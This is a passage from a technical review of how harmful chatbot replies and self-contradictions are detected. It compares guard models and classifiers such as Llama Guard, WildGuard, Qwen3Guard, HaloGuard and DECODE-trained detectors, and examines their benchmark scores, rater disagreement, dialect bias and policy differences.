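Differences in sampling largely explain the apparent conflict with DiaSafety. Pavlopoulos and colleagues sampled ordinary Wikipedia comments and found that context mattered for about one in 20. For DiaSafety, Sun and colleagues deliberately gathered cases in which context matters and discarded replies that were offensive on their own. Their 13-point gain measures how much context helps with such cases. BAD, where context added 2.5 points, falls between the two.

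A detector's recall depends heavily on what share of toxic replies are toxic only in context, and none of these studies shows that share for everyday chatbot use. Suppose a detector that receives only the reply catches 90% of openly toxic replies and 6% of those that are toxic only in context, which is about Perspective's recall on DiaSafety. It would catch 82% of all toxic replies if a tenth of them were toxic only in context, but 48% if half were.

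### Insults without offensive words

A detector has to infer the stereotype behind the compliment to catch a remark like "You write surprisingly well for someone from there." The remark contains no offensive word, and context doesn't help much, because a reader who knows only that "there" is a country can already tell that the remark is an insult.

In *ShieldLM*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested several detectors on DiaSafety and on a set of implicitly toxic replies written by language models. The table gives F1 for unsafe replies, in per cent. Llama Guard and ShieldLM are guard models, which are language models trained to label replies as harmful under a written policy.

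| Detector | Implicit toxicity | DiaSafety |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 14.1 | 20.7 |
| Llama Guard | 45.0 | 45.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 30.2 | 35.1 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 73.2 | 58.6 |
| ShieldLM | 83.9 | 66.4 |

Perspective's scores are not entirely comparable with the others, because Zhang and colleagues gave it only the reply, while the language models also received the user's message. But Llama Guard 2 still missed most of the implicit toxicity, even with the message. GPT-4 did far better without special training for the task, presumably because it had learned more about what people imply. Both GPT-4 and ShieldLM were less successful on DiaSafety, where ShieldLM scored 66.4% after training on more than 13,000 other labelled exchanges. Sun and colleagues trained a much smaller classifier on DiaSafety itself, and it scored 84.7% in their own test. As with BAD, training on examples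 like those in the test seems to have mattered more than model size.

Implicit toxicity is still harder to detect than explicit toxicity. In a test on text combined with images, *ShieldVLM* (2025) found that moderation services and general models scored lower on implicit toxicity, and that a version of Llama Guard built for images also struggled. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that even GPT-4o often misreads hateful metaphors.

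### Dialect and identity terms

Classifiers also flag harmless text because of the way it is written. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) compared toxic-bert's scores for African-American English and Standard American English. Toxic-bert is a widely used classifier from Unitary, the company behind Detoxify. On average, it scored the African-American English text as 1.8 times more toxic, and its scores for "identity hate" were 8.8 times higher.

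These are ratios of average scores, so they don't measure how many harmless messages a platform would flag. A score that rises from 0.01 to 0.09 is nine times as high but still far below any usual threshold. Ghimire argues that the threshold, which people choose, turns a biased score into unequal treatment.

The bias comes at least partly from the training labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews evidence that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. It also describes a study in which raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to consider this dialect toxic. A test set labeled by similar raters can't reveal such a bias, because a classifier that repeats their mistakes is scored as correct.

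Words for identities cause a similar problem. If "gay" appears in the training data mostly inside insults, a classifier learns to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity, and "I'm a gay man" gets a higher score than it should. The same review cites Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), who ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through a popular toxicity-scoring service. The service rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

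Larger language models have not eliminated the dialect problem. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's possible replies during training. These models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American Language than on White Mainstream English. Like toxicity detectors, reward models learn from human judgements, though they do not detect toxicity.

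Dialect bias could affect even a chatbot that writes only standard English, because a detector that receives the whole conversation also receives the user's words, and these could raise the toxicity score of a polite reply. Adding context may therefore reduce missed abuse but increase false alarms, unless the detector has learned to judge the reply in light of the user's message instead of adding up the toxicity of both. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) argue in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* that toxicity arises when an audience interprets a remark in a particular social setting, which is why detectors that look only at the text both flag dialect and miss coded abuse.

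### Disagreement among raters

The people who label replies differ, just as audiences do. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, measured how much by having many people rate the same replies. They took 350 conversations of at most five turns in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, and recruited 123 raters in the United States, balanced by age group and ethnicity. Every rater judged the final reply in every conversation. Removing 19 careless raters left 104 ratings of each reply, compared with three to five in most datasets.

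Just over 60% of the 36,400 ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". A rating counted as unsafe if the rater answered yes to any of 16 questions, some of them about misinformation or political bias, so the figures cover more than toxicity. A trust-and-safety expert also labelled each conversation, and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. The expert labelled 30% of the conversations "unsafe" when the majority said "safe", and 4% "safe" when the majority said "unsafe".

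These figures show how much a detector's score can depend on whose labels count as correct. Suppose the experts considered half of the conversations unsafe, roughly the share the sampling aimed for. A detector that always matched the majority's verdict would score 100% against the majority's labels, but against the experts' labels its precision would be 83%, its recall 40% and its F1 54%.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, worked out how well a detector could do if it had to agree with individual raters instead of a majority. They used 1.8 million online comments, each rated by four to ten people. Some disagreement is just carelessness, so they first estimated how often raters depart from their own usual opinion, using about 100,000 ratings from people who had judged the same comment more than once. If a rater gives an untypical answer with probability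 *p*, two of that rater's answers to the same question will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For comments that 55% to 60% of raters found toxic, repeated answers differed 29.1% of the time, so *p* was 17.6%. They used such estimates to remove the share of ratings that were probably careless mistakes.

They then scored a hypothetical perfect classifier, which always predicts the majority label, against the individual opinions that remained. Its precision was 77.4% and its recall 49.4%, which gives an F1 of 60%. No classifier that gives each comment a single label can be expected to agree with these raters much better. A real model had an AUC of 0.973 against majority labels but only 0.726 against individual opinions.

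An invented example helps explain the low recall. Suppose ten people rate each of 100 comments. Eight of the ten object to each of five comments as toxic, two of the ten object to each of another 20, and nobody objects to the other 75. A classifier that perfectly predicts the majority view flags only the first five comments. It captures 40 of the 80 objections, for a recall of 50%, and misses the other 40 because they concern comments that most raters consider fine. Of the 50 ratings of the flagged comments, 40 agree with the flag, so precision is 80% and F1 is 62%.

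The 60% ceiling applies only to this way of scoring. A detector scored against majority labels can exceed it, as the classifiers trained on BAD and DiaSafety did, but the majority of a small panel depends partly on which raters are chosen. If 40% of the population would object to a reply, a panel of three randomly chosen raters will label it unsafe 35% of the time. Two such panels will disagree 46% of the time, and in those cases no detector can match both. Small differences between two good detectors may therefore mean little when a test set contains many borderline replies.

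Better instructions can resolve some of the disagreement. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, separate three causes: raters misunderstand the task, the policy is ambiguous, or people hold different values. They warn, for instance, that raters who should judge only the chatbot's reply may judge the whole exchange and label a good answer to a hateful message unsafe. Their method fits a simple model to each rater's past labels to show which features of a text that person treats as unsafe.

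Zhang and colleagues let annotators mark a reply as controversial and write two rules for it, a strict one that makes it unsafe and a loose one that makes it safe. Their detector, ShieldLM, learned to follow whichever rule the operator supplies. When they examined 50 cases in which GPT-4 had disagreed with human labels, 42% were controversial in this sense, so many of GPT-4's apparent errors came from applying a different standard than the annotators did.

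### Harm in longer conversations

DiaSafety has only one message of context per reply, but some harm builds up over many turns. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested guard models on such conversations. On the human-written ones, a small version of Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.695, and the newer Qwen3Guard had 0.997. Guard models can therefore catch some harm of this kind, although the nearly perfect score suggests that the safe and unsafe conversations in this collection were fairly easy to tell apart.

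*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) contains 2,123 real conversations with Replika, a chatbot that people talk to as a friend or partner. The conversations, with an average of seven messages each, come from screenshots that users had posted on Reddit. Ren and colleagues asked 20 language models to assign each conversation to one of eight kinds of harm or to "no-harm". GPT-4o was right about 86% of the time, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 83%, and the small Llama-3-8B 26%. Even the stronger models had trouble with manipulation, which rarely involves offensive words, and they labelled some harmless conversations as unsafe.

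The way Ren and colleagues chose the conversations affects both findings. They screened almost 44,000 snippets with six language models and kept only conversations that at least four of the six flagged. The harmless conversations in the benchmark are therefore ones that most of these models had wrongly flagged, and false alarms should be less common in ordinary use. The screening also excluded harm that at least half of the models missed, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how much subtle manipulation language models miss altogether. The human annotator also revised the labels after seeing the models' most common answer, which probably brought the labels closer to the models' answers.

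## How well do language models judge whether a reply is harmful?

A guard model, such as Llama Guard or ShieldLM, receives a written policy, the conversation and the reply, and outputs a label, sometimes with a category of harm or an explanation. A fine-tuned classifier, such as the one Xu and colleagues trained on BAD, is not given a policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier has to infer the policy from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common, so changing the definition of harm means retraining it. With a guard model, editing the policy may be enough.

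### From policy to label

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, described an early guard model from Meta. Its input has four parts:

1. A policy, which lists numbered categories of harm and describes what is acceptable in each.
2. An instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's.
3. The conversation, which can have one turn or many.
4. The output format. The first line must be "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories violated.

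In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot replies, "Go to the zoo, steal one." The prompt is safe, but the reply falls under criminal planning. Harmful prompts also commonly get harmless replies, as when a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb. Judging prompts and judging replies are therefore separate tasks, and a model that does well on one may do poorly on the other.

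Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard on about three-quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and replies. For some training examples, they removed every violated category from the policy and changed the label to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply the policy it was given. On the examples not used for training, Llama Guard's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for replies, compared with 0.728 and 0.699 for Perspective. These figures are not comparable with F1 scores. The test favoured Llama Guard because the labels followed Llama Guard's own policy, which includes categories such as illegal weapons that Perspective was not built to detect.

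Some guard models are harder to adapt to a new policy than others. The later Llama Guard 4 applies its own list of harms by default, which *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had to override to test the model with the policy of the social network Bluesky. Output formats also differ. DynaGuard receives numbered rules and a transcript and answers PASS or FAIL, according to the instructions reproduced in *SafePyramid* (2026).

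### ToxicChat and real user prompts

Most toxicity detectors before 2023 were trained on social media and website comments, where people state their views. Chatbot users more often ask questions or give instructions, and a polite request can still be for something vile. To test detectors on such requests, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *ToxicChat* from 10,166 messages that people had sent to an online demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. About 7% were toxic. ToxicChat labels the user's opening message, not the chatbot's reply.

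Perspective found only 2.7% of the toxic messages in ToxicChat at its recommended threshold, for an F1 of 5.3%. OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 of 20.6%. Lin and colleagues trained the same RoBERTa classifier on different data. Its F1 was 28.4% after training on website comments from Jigsaw, 42.7% after training on six older datasets together, and 72.1% after training on half of ToxicChat. As with BAD, the classifier did best when it was trained on the kind of conversation it was tested on.

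Lin and colleagues also tried to detect toxic user messages from the chatbot's reply. A classifier given only the reply scored 63.3%, perhaps because refusals revealed some of the toxic requests. It scored 72.6% when given both the message and the reply, hardly better than with the message alone. These results don't show whether a detector needs the message to judge a reply, because all the labels are for the message.

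### WildGuard and Qwen3Guard

In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained one guard model to judge whether a prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. Labeling refusals makes it possible to find needless ones, which a harm label misses. For example, if a user asks how to kill a Python process, meaning a computer program, the reply is harmless whether the chatbot explains how to do it or refuses to assist with violence.

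WildGuard's training set contains 48,783 prompts on their own and 37,976 prompts with replies, many of them written and labelled by language models. When Rao and colleagues checked 500 of GPT-4's labels against human majority votes, GPT-4 agreed with people 92% of the time on whether prompts were harmful and 82% of the time on whether replies were. On the team's own test, WildGuardTest, WildGuard's F1 was 88.9% for prompts and 75.4% for replies, compared with 87.9% and 77.3% for GPT-4. Scores are probably lower for replies partly because models refuse some harmful prompts, which leaves fewer harmful replies than harmful prompts to find. People also found replies hard to judge. Agreement among the three annotators on whether replies were harmful was 0.50, close to the 0.53 among BAD's judges on a similar scale.

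Alibaba's Qwen3Guard added a third label, "controversial", to "safe" and "unsafe". Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines controversial text as text whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. The training set has more than 1.19 million examples, of which 58.8% are replies. Language models voted on the labels for examples that people had not labelled. To find controversial examples, the developers split the data in half and trained a strict and a lenient model on each half by varying the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. They then ran each pair of models on the other half and marked an example as controversial when the two disagreed.

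An operator can count controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). This choice greatly affects scores on prompts. The largest Qwen3Guard scored 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode on ToxicChat, but 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode on Aegis, another set of prompts. The reported average of 90.0% over seven prompt tests uses the better mode for each test. An operator has to choose one mode, and either alone averages about 86%.

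The two modes differ by less than two points on six of the seven tests of replies. Qwen Team suggests that creators of prompt tests disagree about whether to block a risky request immediately or wait to see how the chatbot responds, a question that no longer arises once there is a reply to judge.

### Policies supplied by the operator

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The operator supplies a policy of their choice with the text to be judged, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The operator can read that reasoning, but OpenAI warns that it may contain invented content or misstate the policy. The method comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. OpenAI does not say how much training data it used.

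OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives an F1 of 79.3% on ToxicChat for the larger model and 79.9% for the smaller. Both scored 82.9% on OpenAI's own moderation dataset. These scores almost entirely measure how well the models judge prompts, and the report contains no F1 for replies.

In another test, the models received several policies at once and had to label each text correctly under all of them. The larger model did so for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores. For example, a model that judged each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right for only 48% of texts.

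OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning about every message is slow and expensive, so in some areas OpenAI uses small classifiers to select text for Safety Reasoner to examine. Even so, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches.

Shieldstral, a guard from the French company Mistral with 3 billion parameters, avoids the written reasoning. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, turned each policy into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" The model compares its internal scores for the answers "yes" and "no", *z*(yes) and *z*(no), and calculates

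*s* = exp(*z*(yes)) / (exp(*z*(yes)) + exp(*z*(no))).

It flags the text if *s* reaches 0.5. A policy with many categories can require many questions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* describes asking Shieldstral ten questions about each Bluesky post.

Calvi and colleagues trained Shieldstral on about 54.1 million samples, including 4.5 million with images. Many samples pair the same text with different questions. For example, a message encouraging someone to set fire to a building while people sleep is labeled "yes" for physical violence but "no" for a related harm it doesn't contain. These pairs keep the model from answering "yes" to every question about an unpleasant text. On a set of new policies, Shieldstral's F1 was 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. Language models generated the test texts, which may be tidier than real ones.

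Calvi and colleagues think being able to reason about an unfamiliar policy helped gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning seems less useful when the kinds of harm are familiar. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that ResponseGuard, which outputs only a label, had an average F1 of 77.3% on replies, including replies about images. Two guards that reason before giving a label scored 76.6% and 77.1%. The differences are tiny, and the reasoning guards did slightly better on several of the smaller tests.

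### Judging the prompt instead of the reply

A guard that receives both the prompt and the reply can still ignore the reply. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) found this problem in a guard they had trained on 478,532 replies. Almost 98% of the unsafe replies in that set were harmful from the first word, so training did little to make the model use the rest of the reply.

Researchers tested a guard model on 332 pairs of replies they had written, each with a safe and an unsafe reply to the same prompt. The guard flagged only the unsafe reply in 13.9% of the pairs, both replies in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. Yet its average F1 on six English tests of replies was 72.8%, higher than Llama Guard 3's 70.5%. Evidently a guard can score fairly well on tests of replies while mostly judging the prompts.

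Lenin and colleagues then wrote 106,043 more replies aimed at the guard's mistakes, pairing each safe reply with an unsafe one to the same prompt. They trained a copy of the guard on these replies and averaged its weights with the original's. The resulting model, HaloGuard 2.0, had a mean score of 83.6% on the six tests, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. It estimates the probability of harm after each token (a word or part of a word), so an operator can cut off a reply partway through. Its only labels are safe and unsafe.

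The improvement is probably somewhat inflated. Lenin and colleagues excluded test examples from the new training data, but some of that data imitated the kinds of mistakes the guard had made on those tests. They also used the tests to choose the thresholds. When they chose thresholds on one half of each test and scored the guard on the other half, the average was only slightly lower, at 83.3%. This check does not address the choice of training data.

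### Comparing guards on replies

Lenin and colleagues collected the following average F1 scores, in per cent, from their own measurements and other developers' reports. The English averages cover seven tests for prompts and six for replies. The last column shows scores on PolyGuardPrompts, a test in 17 languages, including English.

| Guard | Parameters | Prompts, English | Replies, English | Replies, 17 languages |
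|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 79.4 | 70.5 | 65.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 75.9 | 68.9 | 53.4 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 85.8 | 81.4 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3Guard (strict in English) | 8 billion | 86.2 | 83.6 | 77.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 88.1 | 80.9 | 80.0 |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 88.9 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| HaloGuard (a separate model for each column) | 0.8 billion | 90.9 | 83.6 | 83.1 |

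All of these guards scored lower on replies than on prompts. The prompt and reply tests differ, but the gap also appears on WildGuardTest, which labels prompts and replies from the same exchanges. The largest Qwen3Guard scored 88.9% on prompts and 78.9% on replies in that test.

Guard developers produced all the scores in the table. The closest thing to an independent check is one developer testing another's guard. Calvi and colleagues measured the scores for gpt-oss-safeguard and retested several older guards on PolyGuardPrompts. For four of five guards, their scores for replies were within two points of those in earlier reports. The fifth, ShieldGemma, scored 31.8% in their test and 46.8% in the earlier one, so a different set-up can occasionally affect a score more than the choice of guard.

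HaloGuard's tiny lead over Qwen3Guard on English replies depends on one test, SafeRLHF, where HaloGuard's F1 was 81.7% and Qwen3Guard's was 70.5%. Without that test, Qwen3Guard would lead by about two points, 86.2% to 84.0%. The guards may not have been tested on the same SafeRLHF examples, since Lenin and colleagues used 5,978 replies and Calvi and colleagues list 2,000. In the larger set, 55.2% of the replies are unsafe, so flagging every reply would give an F1 of 71.1%. If the other developers' samples had a similar share of unsafe replies, every guard in the table except HaloGuard did worse than that. Qwen3Guard fell just short, WildGuard was next at 64.2%, and Llama Guard 4 scored only 42.5%.

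**False alarms.** The average F1 also doesn't show how often a guard flags harmless replies. HaloGuard 2.0 wrongly flagged 14.3% of the harmless replies in the six tests combined. Its rate was 27.0% on Aegis 2.0 but 5.4% on XSTest-Response, where many prompts only sound dangerous and most replies are harmless. WildGuard did better on XSTest-Response, where its F1 of 94.7% means it wrongly flagged at most nine of the 368 harmless replies, about 2%.

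On WildGuardTest, HaloGuard wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless replies but missed 30.1% of harmful ones. It used the same pair of thresholds on every test, which is more realistic than tuning them for each one because an operator cannot know which test a real conversation will resemble.

**Other languages.** Models that judge replies accurately in English can be much less accurate in other languages. WildGuard scored 74.5% on the English replies in PolyGuardPrompts but 44.4% on the Arabic ones. The largest Qwen3Guard model scored about 78% in English and 77% in Arabic in strict mode; its developers had translated training examples into 15 other languages. HaloGuard's multilingual model was trained on more than a million replies in 17 languages, but it missed 22.2% of harmful replies in Hindi, compared with 4.6% in English.

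**Long conversations.** These averages are weak evidence of how well models judge harm that develops over many turns, because WildGuardTest, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF all pair one prompt with one reply. Lenin and colleagues list scoring whole conversations as future work. In *Stateful Guardrails*, a small Llama Guard 3 did far worse than Qwen3Guard on multi-turn conversations, which suggests that guards with similar scores on single exchanges could still differ widely on longer ones.

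### One reply, two policies

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a poem and it replies, "This is drivel, and only an idiot would show it to anyone." Two published policies lead to different labels:

| | Qwen3Guard | HaloGuard 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy says about insults | Insults and offensive language are "unethical acts". | A rude reply is safe if it doesn't help anyone cause harm. |
| Label that follows | Unsafe, or perhaps controversial | Safe |

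A guard that flags this reply is correct under Qwen3Guard's policy and raises a false alarm under HaloGuard's. The effect on a score can be large. Imagine a test with 100 replies, of which ten explain how to commit a crime, ten merely insult the user and 80 are fine. The table gives the F1 of two guards that follow their own policies perfectly:

| | Test policy counts insults as harmful | Test policy counts insults as safe |
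|---|---|---|
| Guard that flags crimes and insults | 100% | 67% |
| Guard that flags only crimes | 67% | 100% |

Each guard scores 33 points lower when the test uses the other's policy, even though neither misreads any replies. The guard that flags only crimes would be a bad choice for an open-domain chatbot that might insult its users, however high its average score on tests of dangerous instructions.

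The scores of real guard models also depend on what they count as harmful. RTP-LX is a multilingual test of insults, slurs and attacks on people's identity. On its English prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 92.1% in strict mode and 74.8% in loose mode. On the Arabic prompts, it scored 88.4% and 43.5%. The two modes use the same model and differ only in how they treat controversial text. Llama Guard 4 scored 37.6% in English, perhaps because its policy covers fewer kinds of insult. Lenin and colleagues left RTP-LX out of their evaluation because their policy does not treat rudeness as harm.

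A guard also has an advantage on a test that shares its definition of harm. When Rao and colleagues compared detectors, BeaverDam, a moderation model from the same project as the BeaverTails test, scored 89.9% on replies in BeaverTails, and GPT-4 scored 86.1%. But on HarmBench, which defines harm differently, BeaverDam scored 58.4% and GPT-4 again scored 86.1%.

Giving a guard model the test's own policy can reduce the mismatch, though in one early experiment it helped only slightly. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Llama Guard's area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.837 to 0.847 when Inan and colleagues supplied OpenAI's categories, and to 0.872 when they added descriptions and a few examples. A short policy leaves many borderline cases open, and the people who labelled the test had to decide those themselves.

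A substantial share of apparent errors come from policy differences or labelling mistakes. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of HaloGuard. They attributed 18.1% to policy differences, 19.4% to wrong labels in the tests, and about two-thirds to genuine mistakes by the guard. Some errors had more than one cause. The reviewers judged by their own policy, so another team might well have divided the errors differently.

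## How are contradiction detectors trained and tested?

A contradiction detector compares a reply with what the same speaker wrote earlier, so its training examples must contain both statements. Contradictions are too rare in ordinary conversation to collect in large numbers, as *CDConv* showed, so researchers made their own. For Dialogue NLI, a program paired sentences unlikely to come from the same person. For DECODE, people wrote contradictions on purpose. *MoCoRP* (2025), which presents a method for keeping a chatbot's replies consistent with an assigned character, still singles out these two datasets in its review of earlier work.

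### Dialogue NLI

Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2019), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, started from Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations between crowdworkers. Each worker had received a persona, which is a short list of sentences such as "I have a pet dog", and chatted in that character. Welleck and colleagues turned these conversations into labelled pairs in three steps:

1. Crowdworkers summarized each of the 10,832 persona sentences as a "triple" of a subject, a relation and an object, which they picked from menus. "I have a pet dog" became (i, have_pet, dog).
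2. A program attached the same triples to lines from the conversations. A line received a triple from its speaker's persona if it contained the object, such as "dog", or if its wording was very similar to the persona sentence.
3. The program paired sentences and labelled each pair by comparing the triples. Two sentences with the same triple counted as entailment. Unrelated triples, such as one about a car and one about a pet, counted as neutral.

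Three rules produced the contradictions:

| Rule | What differs between the triples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation swap | The relation, such as "like" and "dislike" | "I really do not enjoy preparing food for myself." / "I like to cook with food I grow in my garden." |
| Entity swap | The object, where a person should have only one | "Height is missing from my stature." / "I am 7 foot tall." |
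| Number | The quantity | "I have a brother and 3 sisters." / "I have a brother and four sisters." |

This method gave 310,110 training pairs, divided almost equally among the three labels. It is cheap, but many of the labels are doubtful. Welleck and colleagues had three workers label each of the 16,500 test pairs and kept a pair only if at least two workers agreed with the program's label. A quarter of the pairs failed this check, including 29% of the supposed contradictions. Nobody checked the training pairs this way, so a similar share of their labels may be wrong.

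Some of the disagreement probably comes from how contradiction is defined. Welleck and colleagues also counted two sentences as contradictory if one persona was unlikely to say both. Under this rule, "I'm a lawyer" contradicts "I'm a doctor", although a few people are both. A detector trained on such pairs learns to flag unlikely combinations as well as impossible ones.

The best model correctly labelled 92.45% of the test pairs that passed the check. Of the pairs made by the three rules above, it did best on numbers, at 96.25%, and worst on relation swaps, at about 80%. For instance, it wrongly labelled "canines make me shake with fear" and "i love dogs but hate cats" as entailment. Training on data from conversations mattered for this test. A second model scored 89.96% when trained on Dialogue NLI, but only 47.03% when trained on SNLI, an older NLI dataset whose sentences come from image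 captions.

Dialogue NLI covers only part of what a contradiction detector has to handle. Its sentences are mostly facts about the speaker, such as jobs, pets and tastes, but a chatbot can also contradict itself about a film's plot or the advice it gives. Welleck and colleagues also assumed that every contradiction lies between two sentences, but some involve three or more. For example, "I have two children", "My son started school today" and "My two daughters share a bedroom" cannot all be true, although any two of them can.

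The pairs also lack the surrounding conversation, which can change what a sentence means. In an example from *CDConv*, a user asks a chatbot whether it likes noodles, and it answers that it loves rice. The user then asks, "Don't you like noodles?", and the chatbot replies, "I dislike!" The two replies look contradictory without the questions, but the first is about rice and the second is about noodles. Context can also reveal a contradiction, as with "Dogs, cats" and "I dislike cats", which conflict only because the earlier question was which animals the chatbot likes.

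*Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment* (2019) relied even more on automatic labelling. Its dataset, InferConvAI, has 1.1 million pairs, also derived from Persona-Chat. On-topic replies from real conversations count as entailment, while random lines and generic replies such as "I don't know" count as neutral. But an on-topic reply rarely follows logically from the line before it, so a model trained on these labels learns to recognise relevance as much as consistency.

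### How people wrote DECODE

Nie and colleagues gave crowdworkers the beginning of a conversation between two people and asked them to add one or two utterances, so that the last one contradicted something the same speaker had written before. The workers then marked every earlier utterance involved in the contradiction as "supporting evidence." A later dataset, from *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, adds a written explanation of each contradiction.

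The opening conversations came from four existing collections, covering small talk, emotional experiences and discussions of encyclopedia topics. Workers could write any kind of contradiction. In one example, a speaker hopes that a group of old friends will stay in touch, then two utterances later advises forgetting about them. Dialogue NLI's rules could not have produced this contradiction, because neither statement is a fact about the speaker. It is also looser than the contradiction of the stay-at-home mother with no children, since advice isn't strictly true or false.

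To take part, workers had to label five test conversations correctly. Each could contribute at most 20 examples, which limited the influence of any one person's writing habits. Three other workers then checked some of the contradictions. All three agreed with the writer on 4,121 of them, or 65% of those checked, and at most one agreed on 16%. (The published table gives the first count as 6,214, apparently a misprint, since the percentages fit only 4,121.)

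Contradictions went into the development and test sets only if every annotator who checked them agreed. The training examples weren't checked this way, so some labeled as contradictions are probably mislabeled. The test is probably somewhat easier than real use, because it leaves out contradictions that people disagree about.

Nie and colleagues matched the contradictory conversations with an equal number of ordinary ones of similar length from the same collections. DECODE has these parts:

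| Part | Conversations | Author of the last utterance | Share that end in a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 27,184 | a person | half |
| Development | 4,026 | a person | half |
| Main test | 4,216 | a person | half |
| Human-bot test | 764 | a chatbot | half |
| Turns added | 2,079 | a person | all |
| Contradicted turns removed | 2,011 | a person | none |

For the human-bot test, workers talked with a range of chatbots, including versions of BlenderBot and systems that choose from prewritten replies. They marked each reply in which the chatbot contradicted itself, and some were told to provoke contradictions. Three more workers verified the label of every conversation in the final test.

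Nie and colleagues used the human-bot conversations only for testing. They left contradictions by chatbots out of DECODE's training set because they wanted the examples to be general instead of tied to particular chatbots. The human-bot test therefore measures whether a detector trained on contradictions that people wrote deliberately can recognise those that chatbots make by accident.

### Two designs

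The simpler detector, which Nie and colleagues call unstructured, receives the whole conversation at once. It joins all the earlier utterances into one text, with markers showing who wrote each, and estimates the probability that the last utterance contradicts that text:

*ŷ* = *f*([*u*₀, *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ₋₁], *u*ₙ)

Here *u*ₙ is the last utterance, *f* is the fine-tuned classifier and *ŷ* is the estimated probability. The classifier has to learn for itself which parts of the history matter.

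The other design, called utterance-based, splits the problem into pairs. Let *S* be the set of earlier utterances by the speaker of *u*ₙ. A classifier *f*ᵁᴮ compares each of them separately with the last utterance, and the detector takes the highest probability:

*ŷ* = max { *f*ᵁᴮ(*u*ᵢ, *u*ₙ) : *u*ᵢ ∈ *S* }

Suppose a chatbot has taken four turns in a conversation that the user opened. Its replies are *u*₁, *u*₃, *u*₅ and *u*₇, and the last one is "I drove to work this morning." The classifier might give these invented probabilities:

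| Earlier reply | Probability that *u*₇ contradicts it |
|---|---|
| *u*₁: "I never learned to drive." | 0.94 |
| *u*₃: "I work nights at a bakery." | 0.31 |
| *u*₅: "My sister lives in Leeds." | 0.02 |

The result is *ŷ* = max(0.94, 0.31, 0.02) = 0.94. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the detector flags the reply. Taking the maximum keeps unrelated turns from lowering the score of a clear contradiction. The average of the three scores would be 0.42, and the detector would miss the contradiction.

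The detector can also point to its evidence, which is every earlier utterance whose probability exceeds a second threshold, *η*:

*I* = { *i* : *f*ᵁᴮ(*u*ᵢ, *u*ₙ) > *η* }

The evidence in the example is only *u*₁ when *η* is 0.5. Lowering *η* to 0.3 would add *u*₃, since a night worker would not usually drive to work in the morning. The unstructured design gives only one probability for the whole conversation, so a person checking a flag has to search the history for the conflict.

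The utterance-based design has weaknesses too. Each additional turn adds another pair that could cause a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of pairs and its errors were independent, the detector would wrongly flag about 6% of consistent replies after three earlier turns and 25% after 14. The detector also cannot combine three statements, so it would probably miss the contradiction about the two children. It ignores everything the user wrote, including the questions about noodles and cats that are needed to understand the chatbot's short answers.

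### Accuracy on the balanced tests

Nie and colleagues trained both designs on DECODE, older NLI datasets and combinations of them. The table gives the percentage accuracy of detectors based on RoBERTa. Both tests are balanced, so the baseline is 50%.

| Training data | Unstructured, human-written | Unstructured, human-bot | Utterance-based, human-written | Utterance-based, human-bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
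| DECODE | 96.85 | 70.03 | 93.19 | 84.69 |
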